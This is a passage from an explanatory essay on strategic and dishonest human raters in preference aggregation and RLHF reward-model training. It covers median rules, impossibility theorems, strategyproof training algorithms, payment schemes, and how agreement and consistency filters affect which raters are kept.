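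They also applied the p = q = 1 method to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from a 2017 artificial intelligence conference. The papers it ranked highest overlapped 79.2 percent with those the conference accepted. The theorem does not guarantee honesty in this setting, because it assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all reviewers give a paper the same criteria scores. Almost all of these papers had only three to five reviews.

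### How the geometric median responds to strategic raters

Engineers use the geometric median to combine data from many computers or users when some may be malicious. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain, a colluding minority cannot move it without limit. Suppose T raters are honest, S raters collude and S is smaller than T. If every honest report lies within a distance Δ of the honest raters' own geometric median, the final outcome stays within

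$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1-(S/T)^2}}$$

of that median. If 20 of 100 raters collude, the limit is 1.03Δ. It rises to 1.34Δ for 40 colluders and 3.61Δ for 49.

Yet the geometric median is not strategyproof. In the first example, honest reports leave the rater at (0, 1) a distance of 0.62 from the outcome. If that rater instead reports about (0.44, 0.66), the outcome moves to that point, which is 0.56 from (0, 1). Exaggerating would not have worked, because Goel and Hann-Caruthers note that moving a report directly away from the geometric median keeps the direction of its pull the same and so leaves the outcome unchanged. The rater gains by pulling in a different direction. On a line, the only other direction is the opposite one, which moves the outcome away from the rater's ideal point.

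The incentive to misreport is clearest when a group is much more divided on one scale than on another. Suppose the scales run from −10 to 10, and 1,000 raters form four equal groups at (−10, −1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 1). One more rater has an ideal point of (5, 5). If this rater reports honestly, the outcome moves from (0, 0) to about (0.66, 0.01). Much of the rater's pull goes into the second scale, where the others nearly agree and the outcome hardly moves. Reporting (5, 0) instead puts all the pull into the first scale. The outcome is then about (1, 0), which is 6.41 from the rater's ideal point, compared with 6.61 under the honest report.

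El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if an honest rater's ideal point is never more than 1 + α times as far from the outcome as the rater could make it by lying. They prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any α, using four groups like these. With the groups at ±10 on the first scale, a rater with a suitably chosen ideal point can bring the outcome about five times closer by lying, and moving the groups further apart raises this factor without limit. However, these are ratios of tiny distances. With 1,000 other raters, the honest outcome is already less than 0.0001 points from the liar's ideal point.

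The authors therefore think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, but warn of a vicious cycle. If strategic raters understate their views on the scales where people mostly agree, the reports look even more one-dimensional, which gives the next rater a stronger incentive to do the same.

The possible gain does have a limit in large groups, under certain conditions. The other raters' reports must be independent draws from one distribution with a smooth density and a finite average size, and there must be at least five scales. As the number of raters grows, the probability approaches 1 that no rater can gain by a factor noticeably greater than 1 + SKEW(H), where

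$$\text{SKEW}(H)=\sup_{x\ne0}\frac{\|x\|\,\|Hx\|}{x^{T}Hx}-1$$

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average distance at the geometric median. These measure the curvature, or how sharply the average distance rises as the outcome moves in each direction. If the curvature is the same in all directions, SKEW is zero and the rule becomes strategyproof in the limit. For a two-by-two matrix with four times as much curvature in one direction as in the other, SKEW is 0.25. The five-scale condition is a technical one that makes other reports unlikely to fall very close to the outcome. The theorem therefore does not cover ratings on two scales, but in a simulation with 500,000 two-dimensional reports, the gains from misreporting were also larger when the distribution was more stretched.

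To reduce these gains, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a skewed geometric median. The developer stretches or compresses the space, finds the geometric median there and then reverses the transformation. The aim is to weaken the raters' pull on polarised scales relative to the others. The right transformation also depends on how much a rater cares about each scale. If the matrix S contains these weights, the bound becomes SKEW(S⁻¹HS⁻¹), with H now calculated for the transformed rule. It is zero when H is proportional to S². (The paper prints S^(1/2), which does not fit its own formula.)

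The authors leave open whether a suitable transformation always exists and how to find it. In the four-group example, stretching either scale does not help, because the group's resistance on the second scale remains 100 times as strong as on the first. If two raters weight the scales differently, a transformation that removes one rater's incentive to lie can leave the other's in place.

### Why a line escapes the general impossibility

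Often the outcomes have no scales, as when raters choose between three quite different responses. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists its premises: raters may rank the outcomes in any order, at least three outcomes can win, and the rule always picks a single winner without using randomness. Such a rule can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship.

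A LessWrong post, *strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities*, gives a proof for two people, Betty and Bill, who choose between red, blue and yellow paint. The proof relies on a property of strategyproof rules: when rankings change, the winner stays the same as long as it doesn't fall below another option in anyone's ranking. An option that both people rank first must also win. Suppose both rank red last, Betty prefers blue to yellow, and Bill prefers yellow to blue. The rule has to favour one of them, so say it picks blue.

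Now suppose Betty ranks the colours red, blue, yellow and Bill ranks them yellow, red, blue. Yellow cannot win, because it would also have won in the first case, where it ranks at least as high against each other colour. Blue cannot win because both prefer red to it. So red must win, which means Betty also gets her way between red and yellow. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that Betty always gets her favourite colour.

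The theorem doesn't apply on a line because single-peaked preferences rule out some rankings. If the outcomes are low, middle and high, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks middle last, which leaves four of the six possible orders. A rater who does rank middle last, like the earlier rater who thought a half-answer was worst, can sometimes gain by lying under the median rule.

The designer must also fix the order of the outcomes before seeing any reports. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that if the rule derives the order from the reports, raters may be able to manipulate the order.

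### When one judgment constrains another

Separate medians can also be inconsistent with one another. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which must equal the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
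| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the first two medians imply a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median for GDP is 2,900 billion.

Dietrich and List prove that no rule avoids both inconsistency and manipulation when at least three judgments contradict one another as a set but become consistent if any one is dropped. The theorem assumes that the rule accepts every consistent set of judgments, always returns a consistent set and treats people alike. It also assumes that if the group splits into two camps, the rule chooses between them without favouring either set of judgments for its content.

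Dietrich and List first show that a rule nobody can manipulate must decide each question using only the judgments on that question. Otherwise, someone could move the group's GDP figure by misreporting the number of workers. They then show that deciding each question separately sometimes leads to contradictions. Their standard is strict, because they count a rule as manipulable if a lie can move any one group judgment towards the liar's own, even if it makes the others worse for the liar.

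One option is to take medians for only some of the questions and calculate the rest. Multiplying the medians for output per worker and the number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. No expert can move either median towards their own estimate by lying, but they can still manipulate the calculated GDP. Expert 1, who believes that GDP is 2,900 billion, can raise the group's figure to that level by reporting 27.4 million workers instead of 25 million. The results also depend on which questions are chosen. Starting from the medians for GDP and the number of workers gives an output per worker of about 111,500 euros instead of 106,000.

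The conflict also disappears if the experts' figures fall in the same order on every question, because the same expert then always gives the median. The order differs here, since Expert 2 gives the lowest output per worker and the highest number of workers.

Comparisons between three responses are linked in the same way. A rater cannot consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although any two of these are compatible. If three raters rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each of the three preferences has a two-to-one majority. Any scores given to the responses must then contradict at least one of these majorities.

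## Strategic raters in reward-model training

Raters who train a reward model report comparisons rather than an ideal point, so a rater who wants to steer the policy has to lie in those comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues show mathematically that one liar can do great damage, that ruling out lies altogether makes the result much worse in the worst case, and that a version of the median does better under a strong assumption.

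### A report made of comparisons

Their model describes every response by d numbers, called features, such as how humorous or how technical it is. Each rater has a private weight for each feature, and the reward that a response gives the rater is the weighted sum of its features:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\theta_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here s is the prompt, a is the response, φ contains the features and θ contains the weights. A rater with weights of 1 for humour and −2 for detail gets a reward of 1 from a response with a humour value of 3 and a detail value of 1.

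The developer gives each of k raters a fixed set of n pairs to compare. An honest rater chooses from each pair at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula and their true weights. A dishonest rater picks false weights and answers as if those were real. Raters care only about the true reward they get from the final policy. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average of the raters' true rewards.

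Kleine Buening and colleagues define lies in terms of weights to separate manipulation from the correction of random errors. Under their formula, an honest rater whose reward from A is one point higher than from B picks B 27 percent of the time. A rater who picks A every time therefore counts as misreporting, although most people would call that rater consistent.

### Two lies that pay

Suppose two raters judge two responses, a and b. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. They answer enough comparisons for the developer to learn their reported weights exactly. The developer then adds the two reported rewards and trains the policy to produce the response with the higher total.

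| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0) |
| Rater 1's true reward, weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2's true reward, weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1's reward according to false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Honest reports lead to *a*, which gives rater 1 a reward of 0.5. By pretending to dislike the second feature, rater 1 switches the policy to *b* and gets 0.75, but the true total reward falls from 1 to 0.75. Rater 1 could also have switched the policy by exaggerating the real preference, since reported weights of (3, 0) would have given *b* a total of 2.25 against 2 for *a*.

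MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward that any rater gets, but this does not solve the problem. If rater 2's weights are (0.5, 0.5), honest reports again lead to a, where both raters get 0.5, because b would give rater 2 only 0.375. When rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to give that rater 0, so the method switches to b.

The damage can be much larger than the liar's gain. Suppose ten raters each have a weight of 1 on the first feature, an eleventh has a weight of 1 on the second, and nobody values the third. Response a has about 1 unit of the first feature and none of the others. Response b has 0.01 units of the second and about 1 unit of the third. With honest reports, a's total is about 10 and b's is 0.01. The eleventh rater instead reports a weight of 10 on the third feature and zero on the rest. With features chosen as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof, b's reported total is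 then 9.9995 and a's is 9.9990. Training therefore produces b, which gains the liar 0.01 and costs the ten honest raters almost everything.

This example depends on the developer letting the liar claim as much weight as the true weights of the other ten raters combined. If the developer rescaled every rater's weights to the same overall size, b would get about 1 point against 10 for a, and the lie would fail. Pooling all the comparisons would also stop it, because each honest rater picks a about 73 percent of the time, so a would still win about two-thirds of the comparisons even if the liar always picked b. But some raters do care more than others, and both remedies discard that information.

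### From training to voting

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in general, no training method can both make honesty optimal for raters and produce high welfare, even with unlimited data. They prove this by turning elections into training problems.

1. Take any election with k voters and at least three candidates. Replace each candidate with a response that has its own separate feature, so that a rater's weights can rank the responses in any order.
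2. Give each rater a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest.
3. Apply a strategyproof training method to these raters. It picks a response for every set of rankings, so it also works as a strategyproof voting rule.
4. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the rule either always follows one particular rater or never allows more than two responses to win.
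5. If it follows one rater, suppose that rater ranks A first and B second, while everybody else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, which has a total reward of about 1. B has a total of almost k.
6. If only two responses can ever win, suppose all the raters agree on a first and second choice outside that pair. The total reward is then close to zero when it could have been k.

Therefore, no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare with k raters, which is 20 percent for five raters and 1 percent for a hundred. A particular method's guarantee can be lower.

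Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the ceiling to policies that choose at random. In their example, every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice. Following a randomly chosen rater gives a total of about 1, whereas the shared second choice would give almost k. Their proof assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorships and rules that allow only two outcomes, but there are others. For example, a developer could pick a rater at random and toss a coin between that rater's two favourite responses, which gives the rater no reason to misreport them. With five raters, this lottery achieves about 3 out of 5 in the example, far above the supposed limit of 1. If the shared response is instead every rater's third choice, at almost the same value, the lottery's total falls back to about 1. The ceiling may therefore hold for lotteries too, but the preprint does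 not prove it.

These proofs use extreme disagreement, where each rater's favourite is worthless to nearly everyone else, but everyone likes some compromise almost as much as their own favourite. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses when disagreement is milder. Their main example is random dictatorship, which follows a rater drawn at random with fixed probabilities. They prove that its loss is at most the average distance between the raters' weights and the group's average weights, multiplied by a measure of how widely the achievable outcomes differ, so the rule loses little welfare when raters want similar things.

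They also calculated the loss for real preferences in four areas: kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and AI responses (2,387 raters). They estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare, and less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favour of an option but disagreed about how much they counted. In the trolley and AI data, people also disagreed about whether a consideration counted for or against an option.

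This is good evidence that the 1/k ceiling overstates the usual loss from ensuring honesty. It does not show how often people lie, because the calculation treats the weights estimated from their choices as their true preferences. The calculation also relies on 5 to 20 features per dataset, so the loss would not reflect any preference those features miss.

### A median of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a five-step algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs to do better than the worst case. An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable.

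1. Estimate each rater's weights separately.
2. Surround each estimate with a margin of error, called a confidence set, which very probably contains the weights the rater used. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Pick one possible set of weights for each rater and take the median on each feature separately. Repeat this for every possible combination of picks to get the full set of medians that the data allow.
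4. For each policy, calculate its expected reward under whichever of these medians is worst for it.
5. Choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward.

Suppose a policy can set the average level of humour anywhere from −1 to 1, and three raters' weights for humour are estimated at 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 0.2, the true median is between 0.1 and 0.5, which is always positive, so the algorithm sets humour to 1. If the middle estimate were 0.1 instead, the true median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. Any move away from zero humour might then make the result worse, so the algorithm stays at zero.

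#### Why exact reports make it strategyproof

The guarantee requires the set of feature averages that policies can reach to form a box, or hyperrectangle, so that the developer can set the average of each feature without restricting the others. The best policy for any set of weights then maximizes the average of every feature with a positive weight and minimizes the average of every feature with a negative weight.

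Only the sign of each median matters in that case. If the developer knows the reported weights exactly and the number of raters is odd, the algorithm uses a majority vote to set each feature as high or as low as possible. A rater who likes humour and wins the vote already has the best result on that feature. A rater who loses cannot reverse the result by claiming to like humour more, and claiming to dislike it only adds a vote to the other side. The box lets the algorithm set each feature independently, and the rater's total reward is a sum over features, so a lie about one feature cannot produce a gain on another. Separable preferences ruled out such gains for the coordinate-wise median.

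The argument fails when features conflict, as real features often do, because the policy then depends on the sizes of the medians, which a rater can change by exaggerating. Suppose the shares of a response given to humour and detail can add up to at most 1, and three raters have weights of (3, 2), (1, 6) and (5, 4) for humour and detail. The medians are 3 and 4, so the policy gives all the space to detail. The first rater prefers humour and can report (6, 2), which raises the median for humour to 5. The policy then switches to humour, and this rater's reward rises from 2 to 3, while average welfare falls from 4 to 3.

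#### Why estimates make it only approximately so

Even inside a box, developers see a limited number of comparisons instead of exact weights. The rater whose weight for humour is 0.1 can gain by misreporting if the margin of error is 0.2. If this rater answers honestly, the median could be positive or negative, so the algorithm leaves humour at zero. If the rater answers as though the weight were 0.5, the possible medians run from 0.3 to 0.7, so the algorithm sets humour to 1 and the rater gains 0.1. This incentive arises when a rater's own choices may not reveal whether that rater's weight is positive or negative. Uncertainty about the other raters' weights does not create it by itself.

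The gain is small in this example because a rater with a strong preference would not have needed to exaggerate. The general result bounds what rater i can gain, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound grows with d because more features make the weights harder to estimate. It shrinks as the number of comparisons per rater, n, increases, halving when n quadruples. κᵢ, called the uniform policy coverage, measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the features that policies can change. For example, if none of the pairs differ much in length, they reveal little about the rater's taste for long answers, and κᵢ is large. Performance guarantees in this field usually require good coverage of only the best policy, but an incentive guarantee requires it for every policy, because a lie could steer training towards any of them. Raters cannot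 worsen the coverage, since it depends on the pairs and not on their answers.

Another difficulty is that the constant C grows with the factor 2 + eᴹ + e⁻ᴹ, where M is the largest reward the model allows. That factor is about 5 when M is 1 and about 150 when M is 5. When a rater almost always makes the same choice, the direction of the preference is clear but its strength is hard to estimate.

#### What the median costs in welfare

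The second bound covers the loss in average welfare compared with the best policy:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i c_i$$

The first term arises from using the median weight when welfare depends on the average weight, and it shrinks as raters are added. The second comes from estimation error, where $c_i$ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the best policy. Covering the best policy is a weaker requirement than covering every policy. The bound also holds if raters follow a dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other report) instead of being honest. Such raters may exaggerate their preferences but do not reverse them, and exaggeration only makes the signs of those preferences easier to detect.

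Because of the extra factor of k in the second term, the bound is small only if each rater compares a very large number of pairs. With 10 features and 100 raters, and ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the first term is about 0.32. The second term falls to that level only when each rater has compared a million pairs, whereas the whole MultiPref dataset contains 40,000 judgments. This requirement is probably too pessimistic, because the proof adds up the errors of all the raters. On a single feature, the error in the median cannot exceed the largest error in any one rater's estimate, however many raters there are.

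The first term has a more serious problem because it relies on the median approaching the average in a large group, which is true of symmetric populations but not of lopsided ones. Suppose a tenth of raters have a weight of 10 for humour and the rest have a weight of −1. The average weight is 0.1, so welfare is highest with humour at 1. The median is −1 in any large group, so the algorithm sets humour to −1. Average welfare is then −0.1 instead of 0.1, and recruiting more raters does not close the gap. Following a random rater gives a slightly better average of −0.08. The claim that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore needs a further condition, such as the median and the average having the same sign on every feature.

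The preprint contains proofs but no experiments, and the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version mentions none, so this work does not show how the algorithm performs on a language model. The work also does not establish what happens when rewards are not linear in known features or when the developer restricts which policies training can reach.

### Pooled comparisons

Most reward models pool all raters' comparisons and fit one score per response, rather than estimating weights for each rater. In the ideal case, these scores rank responses by their Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of this result for hidden context, their term for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

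In one example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A few users badly need that information. The Borda score depends on how often people prefer a response, not on how much it matters to them, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out. If users instead rated each answer by its value to them, least-squares regression would recover the average value, so strong needs would count. But averaging reported ratings also rewards exaggeration, just as taking the mean does when raters report positions on a line.

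Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda scoring also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the earlier example, three raters ranked the responses A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. One of the first three raters gained by falsely ranking B last.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training becomes strategyproof as raters become fully decisive, meaning that they always choose the response they prefer. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two differ in what happens after the reward model is trained. In their model, the deployed system faces a choice between two responses and picks each with the probability that the fitted scores predict. The table compares this with training that pushes towards high scores, again with β = 5. For the choice between two responses, each of the three pairs comes up equally often.

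| Share of the system's answers | All honest | One rater falsely reports A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, when the system follows the fitted probabilities | 40% | 40% |
| B, when the system follows the fitted probabilities | 46.7% | 40% |
| C, when the system follows the fitted probabilities | 13.3% | 20% |
| A, when training pushes towards high scores | 18% | just under 50% |

When the system follows the fitted probabilities, the lie makes it produce B less often and C more often, but A no more often. The liar prefers B to C, so the lie leaves them worse off. When training favours high-scoring answers, the same lie helps the liar because lowering B's score removes A's main competitor.

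The general proof uses the fact that fitting makes the model's average choices match the raters' on each feature. Everyone therefore gets the same expected reward as if the system settled each pair by asking a random rater. If all raters label the same share of every pair, this is a random dictatorship. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the system only chooses between two responses at a time, and a vote between two options gives nobody a reason to lie.

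The proof also requires that training and deployment involve the same mix of pairs. A chatbot can write countless responses, and developers usually train it to favour those with high scores. This situation is closer to the last row of the table, so the theorem offers little reassurance about ordinary RLHF.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggeration always helps raters who are not fully decisive, meaning that they sometimes pick the option they value less. Suppose a rater gets one more point of reward from A than from B and is one of 100 raters with equal influence. An honest rater would pick A 73 percent of the time, and always picking it would raise the system's share of A by about 0.27 percentage points. If the gap were five points, an honest rater would already pick A 99.3 percent of the time, so always picking it would add less than 0.01 percentage points. A rater who reports false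 weights could always gain more by exaggerating them further, so no report is the best one.

The researchers also bound how far pooled training is from a random dictatorship at a given level of decisiveness. If $m_i$ is the smallest difference in reward that rater i sees between two responses in any pair, and $\lambda_i$ is that rater's share of the labels, the distance is at most a constant times

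$$\sum_i\lambda_i e^{-m_i}$$

A single close call makes $m_i$ small and so weakens the bound, even if the rater is certain about every other pair.

Wojtowicz and colleagues give a general test that explains both failures. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each rater faces a menu of possible outcomes that depends only on the other raters' reports, and the rule gives the rater their favourite outcome from that menu. Pooled training fails this test because an undecided rater could get a better outcome from the menu by answering more decisively.

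The test also leads to a wider family of strategyproof rules than random dictatorship. The developer can take a separate vote on each pair of responses, using any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to win. Majority voting qualifies, as does choosing each response with probability equal to its share of the votes. Each rater submits only a direction, so raters cannot exaggerate the strength of their preferences. Unlike the algorithm based on medians, this approach does not need the features to form a box, because each pair is voted on separately. It does need preferences that are linear in the features, and it covers only choices between two responses.

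### Paying for honest comparisons

Payments can remove the gain from a lie without changing which policy the developer chooses. The best-known method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others. In the first example in this section, rater 1's lie moved the policy from a to b, which raised rater 1's reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and cut rater 2's from 0.5 to 0. VCG would charge rater 1 the 0.5 that rater 2 lost, so lying would leave rater 1 worse off by 0.25. Rater 1 would pay nothing for an honest report, because rater 2 would have chosen a anyway.

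*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts this idea for people who compare options instead of stating what each is worth to them. It deals with resource allocation, where a participant's payoff is naturally a payment minus a cost. For a reward model, the developer would also have to put a price on how much a rater cares about a chatbot's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many real applications.

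Developers can also use future influence as a reward. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform collects comparisons over many rounds and combines them using a weight for each worker. In the paper, a scheme is truthful if honest workers end up with more long-term influence or pay than they would by misreporting, and efficient if its average shortfall per round approaches zero over time. This incentive suits workers who value their standing on the platform, but a rater who cares about one behaviour of the final policy might accept a lower weight later in return for changing that behaviour now.

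A computer could also search for a rule that discourages lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes how researchers do this for auctions by training a neural network to allocate goods and set prices. They penalise the network for regret, which is the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting. To measure regret, the training program has to search for the best lie. The review points out that a weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism that seemed to discourage lying in training can fail when a bidder finds a better lie. A learned rule for combining raters' judgments would have the same problem.

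Researchers are also still working out exact guarantees for simpler linear problems, as in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026).

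## Which raters a filter removes: careless, dissenting or dishonest

An aggregation rule or training method can only combine the reports left after developers have hired raters, checked their work and discarded some of it. Most of the checks are meant to catch carelessness, but those that measure agreement also remove sincere dissenters. Few of the checks would stop a dishonest rater who made some effort.

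### How developers screen raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, partly by how closely their judgments matched those of its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and compared outputs, and the researchers checked both against their own judgments. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The soft cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a grade of 6. According to Coyne, Anthropic picked workers that same year mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, did not filter by agreement, and banned only a few people whose work was very poor.

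Recent studies often recruit through online platforms, which record each worker's approval rate, the share of their past work that clients approved. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a minimum approval rate of 80 percent, and *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) one of 95 percent. Both also used attention checks, simple questions with an obvious right answer. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), researchers recruited a sample that was 45 percent conservative, 15 percent moderate and 40 percent liberal. They then checked for implausible speed, irrelevant comments and AI-written answers, removing 51 people and keeping 7,434. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports removing a much larger share, about a quarter of recruits, for failed attention checks, excessive speed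 or other quality problems.

None of these checks compares a rater's opinions with anyone else's, although an approval rate can do so indirectly if earlier clients rejected work for disagreeing. For the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. They then also filtered by agreement, keeping the three marks on each item that were closest to each other.

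*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports how this filter changed agreement between raters in an earlier dataset. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw marks. The filter, which also dropped the 10 percent of items where even the closest marks were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping items with an average near zero raised it to 0.878, which the researchers take as a sign of good reliability.

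The higher figures are weak evidence of reliability, because the filter selects for agreement. Suppose three raters mark every item at random, so that their kappa is 0. If the developer drops every item whose marks span more than two points, the kappa of the remaining items is about 0.8. This filter would remove 72 percent of the randomly marked items, so the real raters were clearly not guessing. But the raw figure of 0.489 is a better measure of how far they agreed than the filtered 0.878.

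### Whom agreement filters catch

To test whether a filter removes the right people, researchers need data in which the spammers have already been identified by other means. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found two suitable. In one, 123 raters judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and quality checks had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of whom had been marked as spammers.

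The researchers tested three filters. One scores each rater by their average agreement with each of the other raters. CrowdTruth also uses agreement but allows for ambiguous items. MACE estimates each rater's competence, the probability that the rater gives the true answer instead of following a personal spamming pattern. Because MACE assumes that every item has one true answer, a sincere minority opinion lowers that rater's estimated competence.

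Since 81 percent of the survey workers were genuine, a filter that removes nobody classifies 81 percent of them correctly. A filter does better only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers, and none of the three filters met this condition on the survey at any cutoff. On the safety data, MACE and average agreement were more accurate than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters. Accuracy peaked when they removed 2 to 4 percent, which is at most five people, although there were 19 spammers. Every filter moved the average label further from that of the genuine raters once it removed more than about 5 percent of raters.

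Tests with simulated spammers help to explain the failure. All three filters worked well against raters who clicked at random. Against raters who always gave the most common answer, both agreement-based filters did worse than removing nobody. MACE caught all of these raters in the safety data but failed on the survey. The labels for real spammers came from manual and automatic checks that may contain mistakes. The evidence also covers only two datasets, though both are the kind of data where agreement filters are most tempting and dissent matters most.

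Such filters remain in use. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets, lists three whose creators excluded raters for being inconsistent with other raters. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) notes that the creators of POPQUORN removed raters with low MACE scores, even though the dataset was made for studying how raters' backgrounds affect their labels. Some of the disagreement between groups may therefore be missing from POPQUORN.

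Researchers still largely haven't measured whether agreement filters remove some demographic or political groups more than others. Fleisig and colleagues compare spammers with genuine raters but do not break the removals down by group. There is good indirect evidence that this could happen. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. If that group is a small part of the panel, its members will disagree with the majority on those items. How many of them a filter would remove depends on the number of such items and where the developer sets the cutoff.

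### Comparing raters with themselves

A developer can also show raters the same item twice and check whether they give the same answer. The table compares this with measuring distance. Each rater scores one response twice from 0 to 10, and the panel's median is 5.

| Rater | Two scores | Distance from the median | Change between scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissenter | 9, 9 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Strategic rater whose real view is 7 | 9, 9 | 4, 4 | 0 |
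| Random clicker | 3, 8 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Clicker who always answers 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A distance filter removes the dissenter and the strategic rater before it removes the random clicker or the clicker who always answers 5. A consistency check removes only the random clicker. The clicker who always answers 5 passes both checks, but would fail a test question whose known answer isn't 5. The strategic rater would pass test questions unrelated to the cause they want to promote, by answering them honestly.

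Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should establish whether raters have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them. In one dataset, the same person rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Those scores are hard to explain by any preference.

Most of their analysis uses *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 raters judged how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so the researchers looked for pairs with the same meaning but different wording, and found three. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

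Three pairs are too few to rank raters, so Ghafouri and colleagues built a broader measure. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points higher on average. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if a majority scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11.

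According to the paper's headline claims, filtering out inconsistent raters has larger effects, flipping the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifting the mean rating by over 13 points. But this filter flipped the label for only 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent. The 18.6 percent seems to include the 11 prompts that changed under the opposite filter. The shift in the mean is also overstated, because 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, and removing one half moves the overall mean by only half of that, or about 6.6 points. The simulation also has no comparison with a randomly chosen half, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance.

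The inconsistency measure is also open to doubt, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one gets a higher ratio than a rater who gives both 95, and also has a lower average. Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could therefore come from raters who distinguish carefully between prompts. The study does establish that a filter can shift the result in one direction without using anyone's distance from the group. Whether it would improve a reward model is an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues say.

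In their results, gender, race, age, education, income and politics barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, although an analysis of 97 raters could have missed small effects. *PluriHarms* reports that traits such as education and experience of toxic behaviour, together with the content of the prompt, do explain systematic disagreement among the same raters. On this dataset, a distance filter would therefore be more likely than a consistency filter to select people by background.

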